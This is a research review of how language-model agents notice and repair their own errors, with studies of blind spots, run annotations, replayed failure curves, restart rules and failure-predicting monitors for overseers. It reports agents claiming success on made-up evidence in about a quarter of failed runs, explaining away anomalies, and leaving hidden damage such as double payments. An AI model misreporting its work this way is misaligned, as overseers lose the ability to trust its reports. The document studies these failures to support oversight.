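A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when the error it has to correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user made the error, and 30% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because these models could often correct the same error in a user's message.

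Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes this to training data. Typical examples in ordinary training sets contain no words of correction such as "wait" or "however", while the median example contains 30 in one set generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets cut its blind spot by 76%. Tsui also got two small models to correct themselves more often by shifting the internal activity that distinguishes the model's text from the user's.

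For an overseer, this suggests quoting a suspicious step back to the agent and asking about it. But when Tsui took real errors that models had failed to correct and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Mao and colleagues found that agents also give in to false accusations, so asking about a step is probably safer than declaring it wrong.

A model may keep its answer even after noticing a problem with it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebuses, picture puzzles in which the shape and position of characters encode a word or phrase. Among the reasoning records in which a model spotted a conflict between its answer and the evidence, 33 to 67% contained no effective revision afterwards, depending on the model. The share was 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33% for Qwen 3.8 Max. The comparison between models is rough because GPT-5.6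 Sol's visible reasoning averages only about 105 characters per puzzle, against 1,311 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning kept models from correcting wrong answers. They restarted two of the models from points where they had noticed a conflict but still had a wrong answer. Each model continued once with its earlier reasoning and once without it, keeping the picture and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict both times. Removing the earlier reasoning reduced how often Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 57% to 25% of 60 cases, and how often Qwen 3.8 Max did so from 48% to 9% of 44 cases. But the share of correct answers rose only from 10% to 18% for Plus and from 11% to 16% for Max, because the models mostly switched to another wrong answer. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors in cases where the model had been right.

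Qwen 3.7 Plus, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 4.8 did solve more of the puzzles, by 10 to 16 percentage points, when they received accurate observations about the picture.

Remembering earlier attempts can also help, though. In *LEAF*, 20% of the cases with a single hidden cause succeeded only when the agent remembered its earlier attempts, and 1% succeeded only when it did not. This could be compatible with the result from Guo and colleagues, who removed the model's own reasoning but left the evidence in place, because a robot's record shows what its actions did. An agent may do best if it keeps the results of its actions and drops the conclusions it drew from them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains models to work roughly this way. When the model signals a dead end, the software deletes the failed branch from the model's context and inserts a short note on what the model tried and why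 it failed. An overseer who rolls back an agent could leave a similar note.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that when the model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer, early errors had typically carried through to the end. This sample leaves out the errors the model fixed on the way, so it is harder to say how often an early mistake spoils the rest of the reasoning.

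### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-235B can run with or without this reasoning. When the planted error was in its own text, it reached the right answer 33% of the time without reasoning and 88% with it. Adding "Wait" without turning on reasoning raised the rate from 33% to 86%.

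*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the older test of unaided review on five newer models. Its results are more favourable to self-correction than those of 2023, but they depend heavily on the task. The table converts some of them into the share of wrong answers that a review corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong. In SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. The BBEH and HLE rows use multiple-choice questions.

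| Model and task | First score | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

A model can check a SAT solution by substituting its values into the formula, so it seldom abandons a correct one. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such check and changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Given the rates of these two changes, review helps by the threshold formula for interventions only if the model fails more than 66% of the time, and it failed 65%.

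Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on types of problem whose answers are easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Two other language models rated how easy each type is to verify, so this figure is only a rough guide. The more accurate Gemini models gained little, perhaps because they already correct themselves while reasoning.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computing. A review takes two or three calls to the model, but Stav and colleagues compared the result only with a single answer. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that three copies of a model scored 83.0% when they debated each maths problem over nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

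### Training an agent to recover

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recover from its own failures. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and had it attempt command-line tasks. After each failed attempt, they saved the state of the machine. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from that state and was told that the attempt had failed, but not which hidden tests it had failed. Xie and colleagues kept about 10,000 successful recoveries and trained the small model to imitate 6,000 of them.

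The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its work passes the tests. In each round, eight tasks started from scratch and two started from a point where one of the model's own recent attempts had failed. The model tried each task 16 times, and the training strengthened what it had done in the attempts that scored above the average of the 16.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the original model solved 20.2%. Imitation raised this to 25.8%, and the full training raised it to 34.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the failed states, reached 28.0%. The comparison between the full training and ordinary reinforcement learning is the most informative, but it is fragile because the difference is about six tasks and the scores are consistent with a single run of each task.

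One example shows the behaviour Xie and colleagues wanted. An agent had to start a virtual machine that accepts connections on port 2222, but the launch failed. The model with ordinary training changed the processor and network settings and got the same error again. The ReTerm model looked up what was using the port, found a process left over from the earlier launch, stopped it and started the machine.

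Even after this training, the agent usually did not recover from its errors. Xie and colleagues sorted the errors into five types, and for four of them (planning, implementation, verification, and managing time and resources) the agent recovered at most 32% of the time. The rate was higher only for mistakes in using commands, which often produce an error message, while a bad plan usually does not.

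It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better recovery. The trained model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, even though that test has no environment that a failed attempt could damage, so the training probably improved its reasoning more generally. At the start of each recovery exercise, the model was also told that its previous attempt had failed, which does not happen in an ordinary run. The benchmark gains suggest that some of the skill carries over to ordinary runs, but they come from a small model, and the comparison table in *ReTerm* lists GPT-5.5 at 82.7% on the same benchmark.

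### A law of recoverability?

If one formula could predict how well an agent recovers, an overseer would hardly need separate tests for each kind of error. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose one for agents whose tools sometimes fail. They combine the share of runs that succeed, $RR$, with the normalised cost in tokens, $C$, into an efficiency score:

$$ES = \frac{RR}{1 + 0.5\,C} .$$

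They then predict the agent's *regret*, which is how much more it loses through failures and costs than the best possible recovery method would. Later losses count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step, which leads to

$$\text{predicted regret} = \frac{1 - ES}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,(1 - ES) .$$

The paper compares five ways of handling failures, and its formula's predictions of regret look accurate. For an agent with no recovery method, the formula gives 6.88 and the reported regret is 7.17. For FORTIFY, the paper's own method, the figures are 1.86 and 1.87.

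The reported regret figures don't fit the paper's definition. Nobody knows the best possible method, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best method they tested, whose regret must therefore be zero. But the lowest regret reported for the five methods is FORTIFY's, at 1.87. Either they used a different reference or the figures measure something other than regret as the paper defines it.

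The derivation also has a gap. It starts with the share of failures, $1 - RR$, and replaces it with $1 - ES$ by dropping a cost term that is assumed to be small. For FORTIFY, $1 - RR$ is 0.053 and $1 - ES$ is 0.186, so that term makes up more than two thirds of the prediction. The paper also absorbs an unknown constant into the scale without estimating it. It rejects a simpler score, $RR - 0.5\,C$, because its predictions are about 15% off, but they are too high by nearly the same proportion for all five methods. Multiplying them by 0.85 reduces the average error to about 1%, compared with 2% for the proposed law.

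Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say they use "law" as in scaling laws, to mean a stable pattern with a limited range. The word is premature even in this sense, because the evidence covers only models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the score and the regret are both calculated largely from the same failures and token costs. The theory also assumes that tool failures follow a fixed pattern and that repairs leave no lasting changes, which is rarely true of an agent that edits files and remembers what it did. Like the threshold formula for interventions, it describes only averages over many runs.

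### From test questions to long runs

Controlled tests are useful for showing which kinds of error a given model repairs, and with what kind of feedback. An overseer has good reason to wait if an agent has just broken a program and is about to run the tests. But if the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, its tests may all pass, and reminding it to reflect will probably achieve little.

Even when feedback is available, agents may not use it during a long task. In *LEAF*, agents seldom rechecked parts of a task they had marked complete, even when later movements disturbed the finished work. They also noticed small anomalies, explained them away and reported success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 68 runs that went wrong even though the record contained evidence of the error before its effects showed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In *Failure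 as a Process* (2026), coding agents in 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

Short tests usually present an error just after it happens, but an agent may build on a mistake for many steps before anything looks wrong. Newer benchmarks try to include this delay. *ParaRecover* (2026) separates errors from the previous round from those that have spread over several rounds. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) takes failed runs on a desktop computer, removes every error except the one that caused the failure, and hands control to an agent between 0 and 25 steps after that error. This shows how the chance of repair changes with the number of steps since the error. But the handover may prompt the agent to take a fresh look, and an uninterrupted run has no such prompt.

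These tests also score the end result and mostly leave out the steps that led to it. The ReTerm agent checked which process held port 2222 before stopping it. It would have earned the same reward if it had stopped the process without checking, even though on a shared server that process might have belonged to someone else.

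## Records of agent runs: how often agents recover and when it is too late

Researchers have examined the records of thousands of agent runs step by step, marking where each error began and what happened to it. Two of the largest studies seem to support opposite advice on when to interrupt. In one, agents fix about half of their errors, usually within a few steps, while in the other, the errors that make a run fail typically leave the agent only one step to recover.

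### How often agents repair their errors

Duan and colleagues collected 986 runs in which agents worked in browsers and desktop programs, and 273 in which SeeAct, a web agent running on GPT-5, carried out tasks on websites. Two language models independently listed the errors in each run, and three researchers then checked every entry against the record. An error counted as repaired once the record showed that it no longer hindered the agent, even if the agent had worked around it rather than retraced its steps.

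The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents that visibly noticed an error mostly did so within about one step, and the long delays came afterwards, while they tried to fix it. The web repair rate comes from a single agent whose records contain no screenshots, so the lower rate may not be due to the websites.

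The choice of model made a large difference. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, made 1.9 errors per run and repaired 45.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from later that year, made 1.0 per run and repaired 65.9%. Kimi K2.5 made 0.8 and repaired 60.9%. On the tasks where all three models made errors, Sonnet 4.5's repair rate was still about 21 percentage points higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. These models are now several releases old, and current ones probably repair more of the same errors. But current models also make fewer easy errors, so their overall repair rate may not have risen as much.

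After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, against 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned the first time. That may be so, but the agent may also have been able to fix that type of error from the start. Their counting rules may add to the effect, because they count an error that comes back after a repair as a new one. An agent that types into the wrong box five times and corrects itself each time is credited with five repairs, although the repetition might reasonably concern an overseer.

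Repairing every error was also associated with finishing the task. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, the agent completed the task in 60.0% of those where it repaired every error, 18.0% where it repaired some, and 20.6% where it repaired none. The partly repaired runs probably involved harder tasks, since a run must contain at least two errors to be partly repaired, so their low completion rate may not mean that partial repair is useless.

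### When a failing run is lost

*Failure as a Process* starts from the failures. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, with seven models in three different harnesses. The agents failed 1,184 times. For each failure, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an annotation, and two people read the whole run and settled three points in time:

- the decisive error, which in hindsight led to the failure;
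- the lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course;
- the first visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one.

The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12, and the median first sign appeared at about step 16.

These figures suggest that an overseer has five steps to act, from 7 to 12. Yet the median window between decisive error and lock-in was one step. Both are correct, because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how this can happen:

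| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

In the real data, 39% of the failed runs locked in at the decisive error itself, so no overseer could have stepped in between the two. Another 17% left one or two steps between the error and the lock-in, and 44% left three or more, including 239 runs (20%) that left more than ten, which was plenty of time to intervene. Few runs had the "typical" window of one step.

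The same caution applies to the delay before an error shows. *Failure as a Process* reports a delay of around ten steps, but this is also the difference between two medians, so the delay within a typical run could be quite different.

One run shows how an error can stay hidden. GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes folders. `cd` prints nothing when it works, so when the command printed nothing, the agent assumed it had succeeded. It was still in its starting folder, possibly because the search had found no repository, in which case this command leaves the agent where it is. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch and began on the site, and the annotators place the lock-in there. Git normally prints an error when such commands run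 outside a repository, but the record shows no output here either. The agent spent the next 16 steps writing pages in the wrong folder. At step 23 it tried to register the files with Git and got the error "not a git repository".

An overseer reading steps 7 to 22 would have seen a competent agent producing web pages. A single command that prints the current folder would have revealed the error at step 2. Unchecked assumptions like this were the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%. Half of all decisive errors fall within the first seven steps, so an overseer with limited time probably gains more from checking an agent's early assumptions than from watching the end of the run.

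### What agents do once they are lost

Few agents stop once a run can no longer succeed. The next table, from *Failure as a Process*, sorts the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in and gives each group's share of all the steps agents took after that point.

| Behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
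| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An agent that is repairing the wrong problem is hard to tell from one that is recovering, because it has detected that something is wrong and is trying sensible remedies. It may continue for twenty steps. Errors alone don't distinguish the two, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one.

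The last row understates how common fabricated success was. It appeared in 26% of failures, including runs where it accompanied some other behaviour. In 84% of these cases it began at or after lock-in, and *Failure as a Process* concludes from this that agents fabricate because they are stuck. This order may partly reflect the labelling, because an annotator who sees an agent start to invent results has good reason to mark that step as the one where the agent stopped making progress. Either way, an overseer should check any claim of completion made late in a troubled run.

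### Why the two pictures fit together

Duan and colleagues counted every error they could find, whereas *Failure as a Process* selected one error from each failed run because the agent never corrected it. That sample excludes errors the agent corrected in time, so an overseer can't use its short windows to estimate how likely a new error is to become decisive.

Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, of which 50, one per run, were critical. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331, while 31.4% persisted to the end and 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm. Overall, the agents repaired 54% of their errors, almost exactly the rate that Duan and colleagues report for desktop tasks. An overseer who stepped in at every error would have interrupted each run seven or eight times on average to catch the one critical error.

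The percentages depend on uncertain labels. The three annotators in that study agreed at only 0.54 on which steps were errors and 0.38 on what became of them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement in *Failure as a Process* was much higher, between 0.78 and 0.94, but both annotators were shown the same model-written draft. Critical errors also don't always come early. In a larger set of customer-service and programming runs, Qi and colleagues found that they often occurred in the middle or later, because the agents first spent many steps gathering information. The early errors in *Failure as a Process* may be typical of terminal work, where an agent can start changing things at once.

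Some failures have no decisive error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in programming, terminal work and biology. In about 43% of the failed runs, they found no single turning point, and the failure built up from several weak decisions. Annotators who are required to name one decisive error per failure will name one for these runs too.

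Rahman and colleagues found that after a clear first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. The recovery rate is much lower than the 54.8% Duan and colleagues found, but Rahman and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted only mistakes that took the agent off any path to a solution, and only a solved task counted as a recovery. Agents solved 72% of programming tasks after a mistake, but only 19% of terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher programming rate to feedback, because a failing test exposes an error that the agent's reasoning has missed. But the terminal tasks may simply have been harder, and they treat their findings on recovery as directional.

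A return to sensible behaviour is weak evidence that an agent has recovered. In the programming runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors come in clusters, but if these chances stayed constant, a cluster would last only about two steps. The agent then returns to steps that look correct but often build on a result that is still wrong. In 84.1% of the failed programming and terminal runs, the last step looked correct.

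### A time limit on waiting

If successful repairs are usually quick and failed ones take longer, an overseer could wait a fixed number of steps before intervening. *Failure as a Process* recommends a similar rule for agents. It found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took 12, so it advises agents to limit the effort they put into a repair once it runs longer than successful ones usually do.

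An overseer who enforced a strict limit of five steps would cut off up to half of the successful recoveries, since their median length is five steps. The 12-step figure for failed attempts also depends partly on when the run happened to end.

The figures from Duan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the chance of a repair falls while an overseer waits. On desktop tasks, at least half of the 659 repairs were complete within two steps. That left at most about 870 errors open, of which the agent eventually repaired no more than 330. The chance of a repair therefore fell from 55% at the start to 38% or less after two steps. On web tasks, it fell from 33% to about 20% after three steps. An error that has lasted a few steps is less likely to be repaired than a new one, but on desktop tasks the chance is still considerable.

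The handover tests in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* measure this more directly. For three of the stronger models, the table shows how many of its own failing runs each model completed when it took over again without a hint. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Steps since the error | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 27 | 15 of 51 | 10 of 59 | 23% |
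| 5 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 31 | 5 of 39 | 20% |
| 10 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 23 | 3 of 29 | 17% |
| 15 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 16 | 2 of 22 | 13% |
| 20 or 25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 26 | 6% |

The paper reports that the success rate falls to zero 25 steps after the error. It attributes this to the agents' memory, which holds only the 20 most recent screenshots and so no longer shows the error. This is plausible, and a weaker model also failed all 61 of its runs at that distance. But Claude Opus 4.8 had only seven runs there, and at its earlier success rate of 18% it would fail all seven by chance about a quarter of the time. Up to 15 steps, the chance of success falls gradually, by roughly two thirds of a percentage point per step, so waiting one more step makes little difference, but waiting fifteen lowers the chance by about 10 points.

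All of these runs had already failed once because the model missed or mishandled the same error, so the rates understate how often agents recover from errors in general. The rates are also low because the models are good. GPT 5.5 completes 85% of these tasks from a clean start, and the failures left for it to recover from are difficult.

The harder problem with a time limit is knowing when to start counting. In the same study, errors went a median of 17 steps without a visible sign, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. An overseer who gives the website-building agent five steps from the first visible sign starts counting at step 23, when the site is finished. A time limit can cut short long, futile repairs, which account for most of the wasted steps, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody has seen.

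Unless the agent is about to do something irreversible, five steps after a visible error is perhaps a reasonable point to take a closer look. The agent may deserve more time if it has learned something new since the error, such as which program is blocking a port, but probably not if it is running variations of the same command. Whether to stop it then depends on what the overseer can offer instead. These records don't show whether intervening would help, because nobody intervened in the runs. Duan and colleagues trained a program, ReCoF, to predict which errors an agent will repair, but they didn't use its predictions to intervene.

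### What "too late" means

*Failure as a Process* states that "unrecoverable" means its annotators saw no recovery afterwards, so the label describes only what one agent did in one run. When Git reported the error at step 23, the pages were still intact, and someone could probably have rescued the task by moving them into the repository. Shen and colleagues replayed runs to measure the point of no return and found that it came a median of six steps after the decisive step, so labels made in hindsight may mark a run as unrecoverable too early.

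Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, examined whether agents' errors could be fixed. They took 129 real agent errors that had left a lasting change. In one, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system reports success. For each error, they restored the state just after it and looked for permitted actions that would undo the damage. They carried out a working fix for 57 errors and proved from the environment's code that 15 had none. Whether the other 57 can be fixed is unknown.

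They repeated this analysis state by state in 30 runs. For nine errors, they could identify the exact moment at which a fix became impossible, and it was always when the agent took the wrong action. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. An overseer would have had to block the nine actions beforehand, but could have helped with the other 14 errors at any step, however lost the agent looked. The runs come from a single benchmark with simple simulated applications, so the proportions won't carry over to other work. But the results suggest that when the chance of recovery shrinks gradually, this has more to do with the agent's dwindling budget and growing confusion than with the damage.

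Agents rarely recovered in the time they had. Ten models resumed from all 129 errors, and the two hosted models resumed from the 75 errors in two of the three environments. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered without help in 16% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 3%. A full recovery meant undoing the error and finishing the task, and in the customer-service tasks also telling the user. These rates are far below the 54.8% that Duan and colleagues reported, mainly because the errors are of a different kind. A misplaced "SEA" in an address bar is visible on the next screenshot, while roaming enabled on the wrong line looks like a completed task. Most models were also continuing a run that another model had begun.

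Agents that recover tend to continue from their current state rather than return to an earlier one. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered computer-use agents off course and checked whether the agents returned to the earlier state. They counted a return only if the screen matched and the remaining actions of a successful run still worked from there. Without an instruction to go back, the agent EvoCUA-32B returned less than 1% of the time. Directly instructing the agents in the study to go back raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so several had some ability to return but seldom used it.

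An agent that finishes its task by working around a mistake, rather than undoing it, leaves the mistake in place. This matters to an overseer who worries about harm, though not to one who cares only about the task. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, Dokme and colleagues found 84 runs in which an agent made an error and still passed the task's own tests. In 40 of them the error remained at the end, and in some of those the user had paid twice.

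## Replaying failed runs to find where they were lost

The record of a run shows only one path, so it can show that an agent worked in the wrong folder from step 2 and never recovered, but not how often the same agent would have recovered from there. Shen and colleagues measured this by replaying failed runs and plotting the continuation value over the whole of each run.

### Rebuilding a run step by step

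The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests that check each repair. The main agent was the open model Qwen3.6-27B in a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs.

Most of these tasks could not help show where a run goes wrong. The agent failed 28 of them every time, so it had no measurable chance of success to lose, and it solved another 77 every time. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times out of eight.

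For each run, they started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the recorded commands in order. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps. If anything else differed, they dropped the run, because the agent would have continued from a situation it had never been in. This removed about a quarter of the runs, mostly because a command printed something unpredictable, and left 47 failed runs.

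They saved the environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. The agent continued from each saved point eight times, with different random choices. Each time, it received the conversation exactly as it stood at that point and had only the remaining steps to finish. The project's tests determined whether each continuation succeeded. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between two neighbouring points, they ran further continuations from the steps in between to narrow down where the drop occurred. The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run.

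In one of the runs, the agent is fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeed. At step 6, the agent decides the fault must be in a different part of the code and searches for it, and from then on 0 of 32 succeed. The search changes no files, but the agent has settled on a wrong idea and works for another 51 steps before it fails.

### Sudden and gradual losses

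Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. The Matplotlib run is a cliff, while a run on the algebra library SymPy is an erosion. In the SymPy run, the success rate was 6 of 8 after step 5 and drained away over about the next twenty steps while the agent pursued one wrong explanation.

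The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the agent was usually still reading code when it happened. Reading isn't itself a warning sign, though, because it accounts for 81% of the steps with the largest drop and 75% of all steps.

In cliffs, the point of no return came a median of two steps after the largest drop, compared with 13 steps in erosions. An overseer therefore has more time in a gradual failure, but no single event to react to.

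The position of the largest drop is uncertain in any one run. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, it found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The point of no return can be located more reliably, because it depends on a long series of failures rather than on comparing several drops of similar size.

The shrinking step budget also affects the curves. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, and 31% of all continuations failed because they ran out of steps. When continuations of ten of the runs got the full 100 steps from every point, the largest drop came later in four of those runs. Some of these agents had not ruined the task, but they no longer had enough steps to finish it. This is still a loss for an overseer with the same step limit, though a larger budget might be a better remedy than a restart.

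Sometimes the chance of success seemed to rise again. In a run on the web framework Django, 2 of 8 continuations from step 60 succeeded, as did all 8 from step 70, though the run later failed. Shen and colleagues count this as one of two genuine recoveries. But the 47 curves have more than 1,100 measured points in total, so one or two jumps of this size could be chance.

### Judges' labels compared with the curves

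Usually, a person or a language model locates a failure by reading the run's record and marking the first mistake, which takes far fewer resources than replaying the run. Rahman and colleagues collected such labels from people, and two annotators agreed fairly well on the step (0.73, where 1 is perfect). The best of six language models found the step people had marked in only 26.8% of programming runs.

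Agreement between readers doesn't show that the marked step mattered. Shen and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the instructions that Rahman and colleagues had written for judges. They then measured the agent's success rate just before and just after each marked step, using at least 16 continuations on each side. The four judges marked 162 steps in the failed runs. The success rate did not fall at 107 of these (66%), and it fell by 20 points or more at nine. Only seven labels were on the step with the largest drop, and 43 came after the point of no return. In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first states its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth chose step 49, which was a passing test.

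With only sixteen continuations on each side, a real drop of ten points would go unnoticed perhaps a quarter of the time. The share of labels with no drop is therefore a rough estimate, but noise does not easily explain why large drops are so rare.

A real mistake may also barely lower the curve if the agent usually repairs it, or if the agent nearly always makes it, because the success rate before the step then already reflects the mistake. Suppose an agent can solve a task only if it reads a certain file correctly, and it misreads the file in nine attempts out of ten. Its chance of success is at most 10% before the misreading and zero afterwards, so this fatal mistake lowers the curve by at most ten points. The judges may therefore have read the runs correctly, even though the curves show that their labels seldom mark the moment when this agent's chances got worse. An overseer considering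 a restart needs to know that moment.

The judges also read ten successful runs without knowing the outcome. The two newest, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each found a mistake in eight of the runs, while GPT-5.5 found mistakes in four and the older o3 in three. The two newest gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so their judgments are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. They may well have been right about the mistakes, since most successful runs contain some. But an overseer who restarted the agent whenever these two judges saw a mistake would throw away most of the runs that were going to succeed.

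A person with a software background and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled 40 of the runs under a more careful procedure. Of the ten successful runs, the person flagged one and Claude flagged none. But the success rate did not fall at five of the person's ten checkable labels, or at nine of Claude's twelve. Being careful about flagging successful runs evidently doesn't make a labeller much good at finding where the success rate drops.

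Such labels can still be useful for other purposes. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on theirs and used it to pick the best of several finished attempts, which raised success on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%. Picking an attempt requires only a sense of which one went wrong, while restarting one also requires knowing when it went wrong.

### What a restart would gain

Shen and colleagues then used the curves to compare ways of deciding when to restart. They calculated most of this comparison using the restart values from the original eight attempts. The table shows some of the results for the tasks the 47 failed runs came from.

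| When to restart | Failed runs restarted | Average step | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 47 | – | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 30 of 47 | 7 | 29% | 57% |
| At the point of no return | 47 of 47 | 43 | 20% | 53% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 46 of 47 | 19 | 32% | 40% |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 36 of 47 | 39 | 16% | 36% |
| Always at step 10 | 47 of 47 | 10 | 37% | 37% |

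Restarting at the measured restart point, where the restart rule first applies, raises expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the point a judge labeled lowers it by three to eight points, depending on the judge.

On the failed runs alone, however, restarting where GPT-6.1 Sol's labels indicate does slightly better than restarting at the measured point, and a blind restart at step 10 does better still. Both do worse overall only because they also restart runs that would have succeeded. The calculation includes this loss for the judges, using their answers on the ten successful runs, but not for the policies based on the curves, because successful runs have no measured curves. The comparison therefore shows how much a perfectly informed overseer could gain, and one with realistic estimates might not beat the judges by as much.

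Another part of the gain is due to chance. In 13 of the 30 restarted runs, the restart point is step 0, before the agent has done anything, so restarting is the same as continuing and any measured difference between them is random. Excluding these runs reduces the gain from 13 points to about eight, according to a calculation from the published figures.

The real restarts are stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent eight times for each of the 30 runs, and 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The published results for each run can also be split by restart point. Where that point was step 0, restarting and continuing had similar success rates, as expected (26% and 27%). In the other 17 runs, which had already begun to go wrong, restarting roughly doubled the success rate, from 25% to 49%. This rests on only 11 tasks, and some of the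 difference may again be luck.

A second, weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 34% of its runs, which averaged 85 steps out of a possible 100. Shen and colleagues built curves for 60 of its failures. The results for the labels were similar. The success rate did not drop at 63% of the labelled steps, and the two newest judges found mistakes in all ten successful runs. But restarting at the measured point would have helped this agent less than the first, adding only five points, because an agent that needs nearly all its steps seldom has enough left to start again. The restart figures are also weak evidence, because 58% of this agent's continuations ran out of steps, well above the 35% limit that the study had set for a trustworthy result.

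Replay takes too much computing to guide a decision about a live run. Each curve required 331 continuations, and even without the 55 or so that served only to test the judges, that is a lot of computing to diagnose one failure. The method also needs an automatic test of success and an environment that someone can rebuild exactly, such as these containers without network access. Its main practical use is probably to check monitors that need less computing. The same set-up could also test an intervention by giving advice to only half of the continuations.

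### Restarting when a monitor predicts failure

An overseer watching a live run has to predict failure from what the agent has done so far, and will sometimes be wrong. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the same benchmark and harness, and one of its agents also ran on Qwen3.6-27B. The monitor is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps and estimates whether the run will fail. Its training data included the outcome of each run and how many of the required tests the unfinished code would have passed at each step. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, and after that it does so only after several bad scores.

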